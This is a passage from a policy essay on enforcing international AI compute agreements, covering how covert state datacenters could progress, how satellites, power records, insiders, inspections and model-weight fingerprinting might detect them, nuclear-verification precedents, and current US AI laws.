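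Leaked methods could matter even more than either. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if the method achieves the same result with half the compute. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Software efficiency at the frontier now improves perhaps tenfold a year. A project that advanced 62 times more slowly would need 62 years to match one year of that progress, so a leak of that year's methods would save it decades.

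Plan A's design makes such leaks inevitable. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that under the plan, everyone can see almost anything an AI researcher can, such as training code or a model's design. This lets outsiders notice dangerous research and argue for a ban, but it also lets a covert project read that research. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a company nearly discovers how to make AI learn on the job from little data, and the news soon spreads around the world. The scenario describes the breakthrough as "a huge gift" to any covert project.

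The plan tries to limit the damage by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which a small project can't copy. It also steers researchers towards methods that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks, or methods that work only at large scale. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests better information security in his critique of the plan, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). He also suggests designing lawful software and chips for each other, so that the software would run badly on a covert project's older hardware. He presents these measures as partial remedies. They seem more promising for a year or two than for twenty, because outsiders usually find simpler versions of a method once they know it works.

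Algorithms would also come to need less compute even if nothing leaked from a laboratory. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade, and a covert project could do with 500,000 chips what once required billions. Plan A would slow that trend by delaying the use of dangerous algorithms, and the MIRI draft would slow it by banning research. Astral Codex Ten says some easy measures could slow the trend, but stopping it completely might require measures that look authoritarian.

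The last source of help for a covert project is the government's approved datacenters, which could run disguised experiments or most of the work for reinforcement learning. If China had about 17.5 million H100e in approved datacenters and 500,000 hidden, diverting 1 percent of the approved computing would increase the covert project's computing by about a third. The workload verification that inspectors would carry out anyway is meant to prevent this, so weak checks at approved sites would make a covert project more dangerous.

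Chip wear would also slow the project down. A project that needed more than a decade would have to replace most of its hardware in secret, probably more than once. The slowdown calculation assumes a constant number of chips, so it leaves this out.

### A halt or continued development

The danger of hidden progress depends on how fast everyone else is progressing. Under a halt such as the one in the MIRI draft, the lawful frontier stands still, so even a little progress puts a covert project that starts near it ahead. The next table shows how many months of progress at the industry's unrestricted pace a covert project with 500,000 H100e would make in a given time.

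| Length of the halt | Slowdown of 18 | Slowdown of 62 | Slowdown of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 7 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 20 years | 13 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 50 years | 34 months | 10 months | 5 months |

Even a lead of two months after ten years matters if a halt lasts long enough. If governments halted development a year before superintelligence, a project at the fast end of the range would reach it in 18 years, and one at the central estimate would be most of the way there after 50. A halt meant to last for decades therefore needs a much better search for covert datacenters than a five-year halt does.

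Under Plan A, lawful developers take about ten years to make progress that would otherwise have taken one. A covert project 62 times slower than an unrestricted industry falls further behind them every year. The lawful industry also keeps getting more chips. By Davidson's reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden stock that began as 1/400 of the total would make up only 1/40,000 of it by 2033 and one part in 4 million by 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Other countries would also have strong AI systems for defence, which they would lack under a halt.

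This advantage is smaller than it looks from the ratios. A covert project could catch up during Plan A's pause in the late 2030s, especially if it had stolen a recent model. The hidden stock might also grow. If the world had 20 billion H100e in 2033, a smuggler who diverted one chip in 10,000 would collect 2 million H100e, four times the covert project's total in the scenario.

A halt has some advantages over Plan A. If factories stop making AI chips, a covert project can't easily replace the ones that fail. It has no newer lawful model to steal or distil, and if governments also restrict research, fewer published methods to copy. It would probably progress more slowly than a covert project under Plan A, but each step would put it further ahead of everyone else. Larsen counts an indefinite halt among the plans that could compete with Plan A, and the AI Futures Project does not think its modelling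 settles which plan would cope better with a covert project.

### The case for worrying more about approved datacenters

The people who modelled covert projects for Plan A consider a breakdown of the deal a bigger risk. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, calls it the more underrated risk as well. Astral Codex Ten also ranks the collapse of the agreement first and hidden compute second among the dangers of moving too slowly.

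Under the slowdown rule, if China withdrew openly and used its 17.5 million approved H100e for research, it would take about four years to make a year's worth of the industry's progress. That is 16 times as fast as it could with 500,000 hidden chips. It would also have its best researchers and the newest models, and it would not need to hide its power lines.

Davidson's critique adds that Plan A increases this danger over time, because it restrains software from about 2030 but keeps adding chips. If ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion 5 times faster, 100 times as much makes it 25 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033, after the first 100-fold increase in compute, and less than a day by 2040, after the second.

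Unused software would add to the problem, because companies could publish methods that governments had judged too dangerous to use, and a government that left the plan could apply them all at once. More companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start first if it suspected another of planning to.

The figure of less than a day is hard to believe. It comes from extrapolating the rule across a factor of 10,000, much further than the estimate of a 62-fold slowdown does. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that compressing a year of progress into a day would mean getting round nearly every bottleneck at once, with no time to test the workarounds. But the objection doesn't depend on the extreme figure. Even if an explosion took two months instead of a year, other governments would have much less time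 to notice it and agree on what to do.

The seriousness of the objection also depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson accepts that if an ordinary race to superintelligence were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway, the extra chips could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

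The AI Futures Project's main reply is to let each government disable or destroy the other's datacenters if the other breaks the deal, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Larsen takes the objection seriously and suggests a version of Plan A that limits capabilities mainly by limiting compute, which Larsen thinks might be easier to enforce.

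Davidson leans towards first trying a similar plan, in which chip and datacenter construction stops and capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could add compute later if that went badly, but would find it very hard to scrap datacenters already in use. The drawback is that better software, unlike new datacenters, can leak to covert projects. Compared with growth through software, growth through hardware leaves covert projects further behind but makes a breakdown of the plan more dangerous. The choice between the two seems to be the most important one behind the disagreement over which datacenters to worry about.

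Open withdrawal is mainly a problem of deterrence, since more inspectors at approved sites would not stop a government from expelling them. Secret cheating at those sites is a different problem, and it grows with the number of chips. If inspectors could miss 0.1 percent of the computing at approved datacenters, they could miss 200,000 H100e in 2029, which is less than the covert project in the scenario has. In 2033, with 20 billion H100e at approved datacenters, they could miss 20 million, or 40 times what the covert project has. Covert datacenters therefore remain the bigger concern only if checks at approved ones tighten about as fast as compute grows.

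A new method that needed very little compute would change both sides of this comparison. The commenter who cited the FLOP figure from *AI 2027* also asked how the modelling allowed for a covert project that developed a brain-like design and scaled it up. A reply says that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have rarely happened, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That is a fair answer for any one year, but over two decades even a rare discovery becomes fairly likely, and a covert project could use it immediately if researchers published it. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, two governments that distrust each other can no longer rely on a deal, because either could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

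## Searching for covert datacenters

A covert datacenter needs a building, electricity, equipment and staff, and any of these can reveal it. Larger sites give searchers more to notice. For the 500,000 H100e in Plan A's scenario, electricity is a good place to start, because the chips turn nearly all of it into heat that the operator must remove from the building.

### How much power 500,000 H100e would need

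*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would draw about 650 megawatts. Newer chips usually do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska runs 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts. Huawei's chips are less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a site in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. The table scales each power figure to 500,000 H100e.

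| Chips | Kilowatts per H100e | Megawatts for 500,000 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1.30 | 650 |
| Google's mix at Omaha, 2026 | 1.19 | 595 |
| Huawei's mix at Horinger, 2026 | 2.10 | 1,050 |
| Google's mix at Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 0.44 | 220 |

The Epoch AI figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent at peak, so a site as efficient as the Omaha site is today would need 710 to 830 megawatts in total. 404 Media reported that Meta's Prometheus datacenter in Ohio, one of the largest in the world, used 691 megawatts. A covert project that kept all its chips in one place would therefore need one of the world's largest datacenters.

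This will be less true by the time of Plan A's deal in 2029. Computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which would reduce 595 megawatts to about 230 in two years, close to Epoch AI's projection for Omaha. A state that diverted the newest American or Taiwanese-made chips in 2028 might need only a third of today's power. If it had to rely on Huawei's chips, it would need considerably more. Either way, its power demand would stay about the same after that, because a hidden site can't easily replace its chips with better ones.

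### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that analysts use together to identify datacenters in satellite images. Cooling equipment appears as boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

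Cooling is the most useful of the three, but it becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, traced how this happens:

| Size of site | Cooling visible from above | Innocent buildings with similar equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e (about 10 megawatts) | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly much larger commercial buildings |
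| 1,000 H100e (about 1 megawatt) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e (about 0.1 megawatts) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building this small would look odd, because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But the United States has millions of these smaller buildings, so more than 100,000 of them have a cooling tower. Analysts would have to narrow these down by the number and size of the towers.

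Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them. They base this on an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that the limit depends on this one analysis and that an intelligence agency might do better. They think that even a site with 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out with full confidence if its owner is actively hiding it, though hiding it would be difficult.

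Recognising a datacenter in a satellite image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation, has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary images are poorly suited to finding datacenters from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Clouds can also block the view, and a substation next to a building may serve a different customer.

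A government could afford satellite images of an entire country. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over all of China would cost roughly $144 million at that price. It would be harder to decide which buildings in the images deserve a closer look.

#### Construction

Satellite images make it easier to identify a datacenter during construction than after it is finished. FAS lists the stages an analyst can follow, from clearing the land through foundations, steel and roofing to the installation of cooling and power equipment. Most datacenters take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so an enforcer that photographed the same places every few weeks would have many chances to notice one being built. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show where the racks will stand.

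Images from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards at the site of a 100-megawatt datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, five months before the owner announced the project. In April 2025 the owner reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The images were more reliable than the owner's account, but the analyst already knew where to look. In May 2024 the yards could have been for almost any kind of construction project.

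The method does not help find chips that a state installed in an existing building before the deal. Archived images may still help, because analysts can check what a suspicious site looked like during construction.

#### Heat and movement

Thermal cameras show whether a building gives off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising, because the heat from computing is hard to mask. Until recently, commercial thermal satellites showed little detail. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, which FAS expects to be enough to reveal useful signs of a datacenter. FAS lists this as a subject for future research, so there is no good figure yet for the smallest site a thermal satellite could detect. Steelworks, chemical plants and power stations also give off a lot of heat.

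Heat and movement can also show whether a known site is running. In Epoch AI's *satellite explorer*, analysts judged that a building at Horinger was operating, based partly on coloured smears on some of its cooling fans. These smears appear when the blades move while the satellite is taking the picture.

### How well Epoch AI measures datacenters

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public survey of AI datacenters. As of 3 December 2026, it estimates that the survey covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. A year earlier the figure was about 15 percent. Such rapid improvement by a small non-profit suggests that a government could map most lawful datacenters fairly quickly.

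Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, Epoch AI's model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less precise. Manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values it could find. That range somewhat understates the error, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same data. Its further analysis puts 80 percent of power estimates within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at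 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Even a perfect power estimate would leave the number of H100e uncertain. At the efficiencies in the power table, a site with 600 megawatts of computing equipment could have 286,000 H100e with Huawei's current mix of chips, or almost 1.4 million with the mix projected for Omaha in 2028. An enforcer would need to know which chips were inside to tell how dangerous the site was.

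Coverage is thin below 100 megawatts. At Omaha's efficiency, 100 megawatts supports about 84,000 H100e, so this range includes sites that would be very serious violations of either plan. Some larger sites are difficult too. One building of Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

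Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then uses images to study them. It has never had to find a large datacenter whose owner was trying to keep it secret, and nobody else has published a test of that kind of search. The 46 percent figure is therefore not the chance of finding a covert datacenter.

### Electricity records

A datacenter uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could search its customer records for large, flat loads. The main innocent sources of such loads are cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from covert datacenters, because they are also buildings full of computers. The US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity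 of over 10,000 megawatts and individual sites of up to 500 megawatts.

The number of candidates grows quickly as the size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could work through those above 10 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a datacenter also looks like any of several million mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

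National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a covert datacenter. China's electricity use averages more than 1,000 gigawatts, so a 600-megawatt site would add about 0.05 percent. The enforcer needs records for individual customers or substations, and in a foreign country it can get these only from the government under suspicion or by spying. Utility records also leave out power that a site generates for itself, though large generators are fairly easy to see. In 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus datacenter in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15.

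### Purchases and permits

Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a datacenter costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At 595 megawatts, that comes to almost $23 billion, of which about $7 billion is for land, buildings, power and cooling. Someone has to order the transformers, chillers and generators, and the manufacturers will remember a customer who bought so many. In many places the owner also needs an air-quality permit for the backup generators, which lists their number and size.

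*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments could combine customs and financial data. A country might import far more AI chips than its declared datacenters need, or a bank might report an unusual payment to a chipmaker. But customs data would reveal little about chips that a country makes for itself.

Paper records can reveal much smaller quantities than satellites can. The university purchases Kondi traced came to only 56 chips. But a secret state programme would probably leave fewer ordinary commercial records than these buyers did. Lawful cloud companies, hospitals and factories buy the same cooling and power equipment, so an unexplained order is mostly useful as a reason to trace where the equipment went.

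### Researchers and insiders

A covert project also needs people who know how to train large models, and there are not many of them. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and left their jobs in the same few months, somebody might notice, whatever the size of the datacenter. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

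Researchers also disappear from view for innocent reasons, such as joining a secretive start-up, taking a lawful defence job or working for an employer that won't let them publish. Their silence would be more suspicious under Plan A, which requires developers to publish their work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which only two, both from MIRI, include monitoring where researchers work. Such monitoring is fairly intrusive, and most of the people monitored would have done nothing wrong.

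Insiders can report things that no outside observer can see, including what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even if a project split its development over relatively small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a network large enough to matter would need tens of thousands of small installations, with technicians visiting each one, and that it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it.

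The more people know about a covert datacenter, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 500 people know about a site and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 percent. If each has a 0.05 percent chance, that chance falls to 22 percent. Both individual chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently. In a country where informers' families go to prison, the same fear would keep all 500 quiet, so the true chance could be much lower.

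Inspectors can make it easier for insiders to report a covert datacenter by regularly interviewing staff in person, since a government could block phone calls and emails. Legal protection for insiders also helps where courts are independent enough to enforce it. Some reports will be mistaken. For example, a person who has seen guards and server racks may have seen a lawful military computer centre.

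### Intercepted communications

Intelligence agencies could intercept messages between a project's staff, its suppliers and the officials in charge. This could expose a site of any size, and an intercepted order might reveal the site's purpose as well as its address. The messages could also mislead, because officials talk about any secret computer project in similarly guarded terms. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest site that interception could find, and there is no good public evidence on this.

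An agency may also be unwilling to show its evidence, since that could reveal how it collects intelligence. So it might be sure that a site exists but have nothing it can show an international body. It can sometimes solve this by using the secret information to choose where to point a commercial satellite, then publishing the pictures.

### Challenge inspections

A visit is the best way to settle a suspicion, because an inspector inside the building can tell AI servers from a refrigerated warehouse. The site's size matters less for a visit than for any remote method, provided the inspectors have the right address and arrive before anyone removes the chips. MIRI suggests that the United States and China could also inspect some places at random. Random visits would rarely find anything, but they don't require a prior clue.

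In 1998, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. A search for covert datacenters could also lead inspectors to the wrong sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish datacenters from other underground structures.

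The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or that the other country would demand an inspection in return. A compute plan that relied on challenge inspections would probably need to make them routine, so that asking for one would not be an accusation.

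### Traces in published models

A model can contain evidence of the chips that produced it. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. Nobody has reported such a licence. American officials and journalists had already alleged that two of the companies used Blackwell chips, but published no technical evidence.

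The method works because a developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. The program that generates these numbers starts from a number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores arrange the random numbers differently. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their original values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best matched each model's published weights. Four of the six models matched Blackwell chips with 152 cores, and the other two matched Blackwell chips with 148.

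With so many combinations, some will match by luck. Unemployment Labs expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. For two of the six, Unemployment Labs reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips. The only alternative explanation it found is specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. It ruled this out for one model and considers it very unlikely for the others.

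This is strong evidence about which chips created the initial numbers, but weaker evidence about which chips did the training, since a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another. It does not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. For example, a Chinese company could have rented the chips in Malaysia.

Unemployment Labs thinks each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips (about 1,000 to 7,500 H100e) for two or three months. All of these clusters would be below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work well, so a search for buildings would probably have missed what the models revealed.

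The method needs a model's weights, which a covert project has no reason to publish. It could still help at approved datacenters, where inspectors could check whether a model's traces match the chips its developer declared. It might also help if a covert project's model leaked or was found on a seized computer.

### The nuclear record

Governments have been searching for secret nuclear facilities for decades, and their record is the best available evidence on how long it takes to find something a state wants to hide. The dates in the table are approximate, and some governments knew about the facilities before the public did.

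| Undeclared facility | Work began | Exposed | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
| Libya's centrifuge programme | 1995 | 2003 | Intelligence on its suppliers, a seized shipment, then Libya's own disclosure |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An announcement by an exiled opposition group |
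| Reactor at Dair Alzour, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Intelligence, including photographs from inside the building |
| Enrichment plant at Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | Western intelligence; Iran told the IAEA days before the public announcement |
| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

The delays range from about a year and a half to nine years. They probably understate the difficulty, because the table can't include facilities that nobody has found. Routine inspections did not expose any of the six. Some of Iraq's secret work took place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check the declared material.

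Satellites played a limited part because they showed the buildings but not what they were for. American analysts had seen the Syrian building from above before 2007 but could not tell what it was until they had photographs from inside. The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon was in a building that satellites had photographed many times.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997 made it easier to follow up such leads. States that accept it have to declare activities such as nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and can take dust samples elsewhere to test for uranium. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

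However, the protocol has not replaced intelligence. Iran stopped applying it in February 2006, around the time work began at Fordow, so inspectors lost these powers when they would have been most useful. This record suggests that wider access mainly helps inspectors confirm what others have told them, and perhaps discourages states from hiding things.

A large covert datacenter should be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant in one respect. A plant that makes enough uranium for a bomb each year can run on less than a megawatt, while 500,000 H100e need hundreds. In other respects the comparison is less encouraging:

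- Enrichment plants are rare, and few innocent buildings contain centrifuges. The world has thousands of lawful datacenters, and many other buildings look like them.
- Uranium leaves traces for years, and chips do not.
- A nuclear programme has to build its plant and then run it before it has a weapon. A state could hide chips that already work in a building that already exists.

Whether these delays matter depends on how fast the covert project moves. If it needs more than a decade to build superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project estimates, an enforcer that takes two to nine years to find it would often do so in time. But detection that slow could not stop a single run banned under the MIRI draft, because 500,000 H100e could finish such a run in half an hour.

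### Combining the evidence

No one method is good enough, so an enforcer has to combine several, starting with cheap ones to narrow down the candidates and leaving expensive ones for last. Suppose that one of 30,000 datacenters is covert, and that a search of electricity records would flag it 80 percent of the time but would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. The search would produce about 300 false leads, too many for inspectors to visit. If a second, independent method with the same error rates checked the flagged sites, only about three false leads would remain, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. However, both methods would flag the covert datacenter only 64 percent of the time.

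Combining detection methods works only if they make different mistakes. A cold store has a flat electricity load, buys a lot of cooling equipment and gives off heat, so three methods that each look for one of these signs could all flag the same innocent building. An enforcer who counted the three flags as independent evidence would be far too confident that the building was a covert datacenter.

Finding nothing is also evidence. Suppose an enforcer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a large covert datacenter, and that a search would find a real one 80 percent of the time. Imagine 1,000 countries in this position. A hundred of them have a covert site, and the search finds 80 and misses 20. The other 900 have none, and for simplicity the search raises no false alarms. It therefore finds nothing in 920 countries, of which 20 have a site, so the probability has fallen from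 10 percent to 20/920, or about 2 percent. In general, if p is the probability beforehand and d is the chance of detecting a real site, the probability after finding nothing is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A second, fully independent search that was just as effective would find 16 of the 20 remaining sites, leaving 4 sites among 904 countries, or 0.4 percent.

The second search is much less useful if it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose that both searches look for unusual cooling equipment outside, and that 15 of the 100 covert sites have none. The first search still finds 80 sites, all among the 85 it can detect. The second finds nearly all of the 5 detectable sites that the first missed, but none of the other 15. About 15 sites then remain in 915 countries, so the probability that any given one of these countries has a covert site is still 1.7 percent, and more searches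 of the same kind would hardly change it.

The 80 percent detection rate is also a guess. Nobody has measured how often a search finds a large datacenter that a state is trying to hide. If the true rate were 40 percent, finding nothing would lower the probability of a covert site only to about 6 percent. The rate also depends on the size of the site. A search that finds 80 percent of sites with 500,000 H100e might find 10 percent of those with 1,000, and finding nothing would then lower the probability of a small site only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

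Several agencies can make the same mistake without knowing it if they rely on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence reports repeatedly described mobile biological weapons laboratories. Most of the reports came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. Evidence that a country has no covert datacenters can mislead in the same way, for example if the electricity records, customs data and list of large buildings all come from the government under suspicion.

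An enforcer therefore gains most from combining methods that fail for different reasons. Satellites miss datacenters in ordinary-looking buildings, but technicians who work inside can report them. If the technicians are too afraid to do so, thermal cameras may still detect the heat. Random inspections cover only a few places but can reach sites that the other methods would not have flagged. As dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of enforcement. They also point out that if governments track every new chip, they only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

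## Enforcing the rules inside one country

When an approved datacenter fails a check, or a search finds a covert one, a national regulator backed by police and courts has to stop the chips and deal with the people responsible. The regulator has much more power over operators it has licensed than over those it doesn't know about.

### Licences and search warrants

| Task | Approved datacenter | Covert datacenter |
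| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the site | The operator supplies the address | Customs, bank and power records, satellite images, insiders |
| Get inside | The licence gives inspectors the right to enter | A judge has to issue a search warrant |
| Establish a breach | The operator has to show that it complied | Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
| Stop the chips | Suspend the licence, halt the chips remotely or cut the power | Seize the chips |
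| Punish | Fines, loss of the licence, prosecution | Prison, fines, forfeiture |

An approved operator has a business to protect, so the regulator can often get it to comply without going to court. A fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. If a breach is worth $100 million to a company and the regulator would catch it half the time, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Suspension can cost a company more than most fines. If an H100 earns $2 an hour, a datacenter with 100,000 of them loses $4.8 million in revenue for each day it is idle.

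Remote shut-off, which Plan A would eventually give both governments, would be even faster. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the software might not be ready in time and suggests cruder kill switches until it is. A halt signal can't reach a covert datacenter that has disconnected its chips from the network. Chips that needed a new permit every few weeks would stop even when offline, but a project that hid its chips before the plan began would have older chips without this feature.

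A covert case usually starts with a single clue. Suppose the chip ledger shows that 2,000 H100s have disappeared from a reseller's stock. Customs officers check whether the chips left the country, and investigators ask the reseller's bank who paid for them. If the money came from a company that rents a warehouse with an unusually large power supply, the police may have enough evidence for a warrant. This could easily take months, while the chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under six days. Criminal law can therefore deter covert projects and shut them down, but it will often be too late to prevent a particular run.

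Licences also give the regulator some leverage over covert sites. A large cloud company that secretly ran one would risk its whole lawful business. A shell company set up for the purpose would risk very little, so the rules need to apply to its owners and managers personally.

### What American law covers now

The federal government's most detailed conditions on AI chips apply to exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials used to refuse nearly all applications to send these chips to China or Macau. They now consider each one, provided that the exporter meets conditions such as these:

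- The exporter certifies that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau stay below half of what American customers have received, measured in computing power.
- The buyer checks its customers' identities and describes its physical security. The exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
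- A buyer that rents out the chips doesn't pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application leaves out, unless the Bureau agrees.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

These conditions would be useful in a compute plan, but they apply only to exporters who want this easier treatment. A chipmaker that sells to a datacenter in Texas doesn't have to meet any of them. Astral Codex Ten overstates their reach when it describes them as controls on AI chipmakers in general and as a substantial part of the way to Plan A. The exporter has to report the total number of units it has shipped to American customers, but not serial numbers or addresses. If American customers had received a million H200s, the rule would allow up to 500,000 to go to China, about as much computing power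 as the covert project in Plan A's scenario has.

Three states regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places four main duties on certain developers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) adds that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

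New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file its identity, contact details and, if privately held, its ownership with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in that department will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

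Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no such duty in the other two laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has followed the act and its own framework. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a secret project might never release anything.

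| Law | Who has duties | Does it reach datacenters? | Does it require a chip register? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 export rule | Exporters of H200-class chips to China or Macau | Only the buyer's, through the exporter | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No | No, but large developers file their details |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | No | No, but the state lists large developers |

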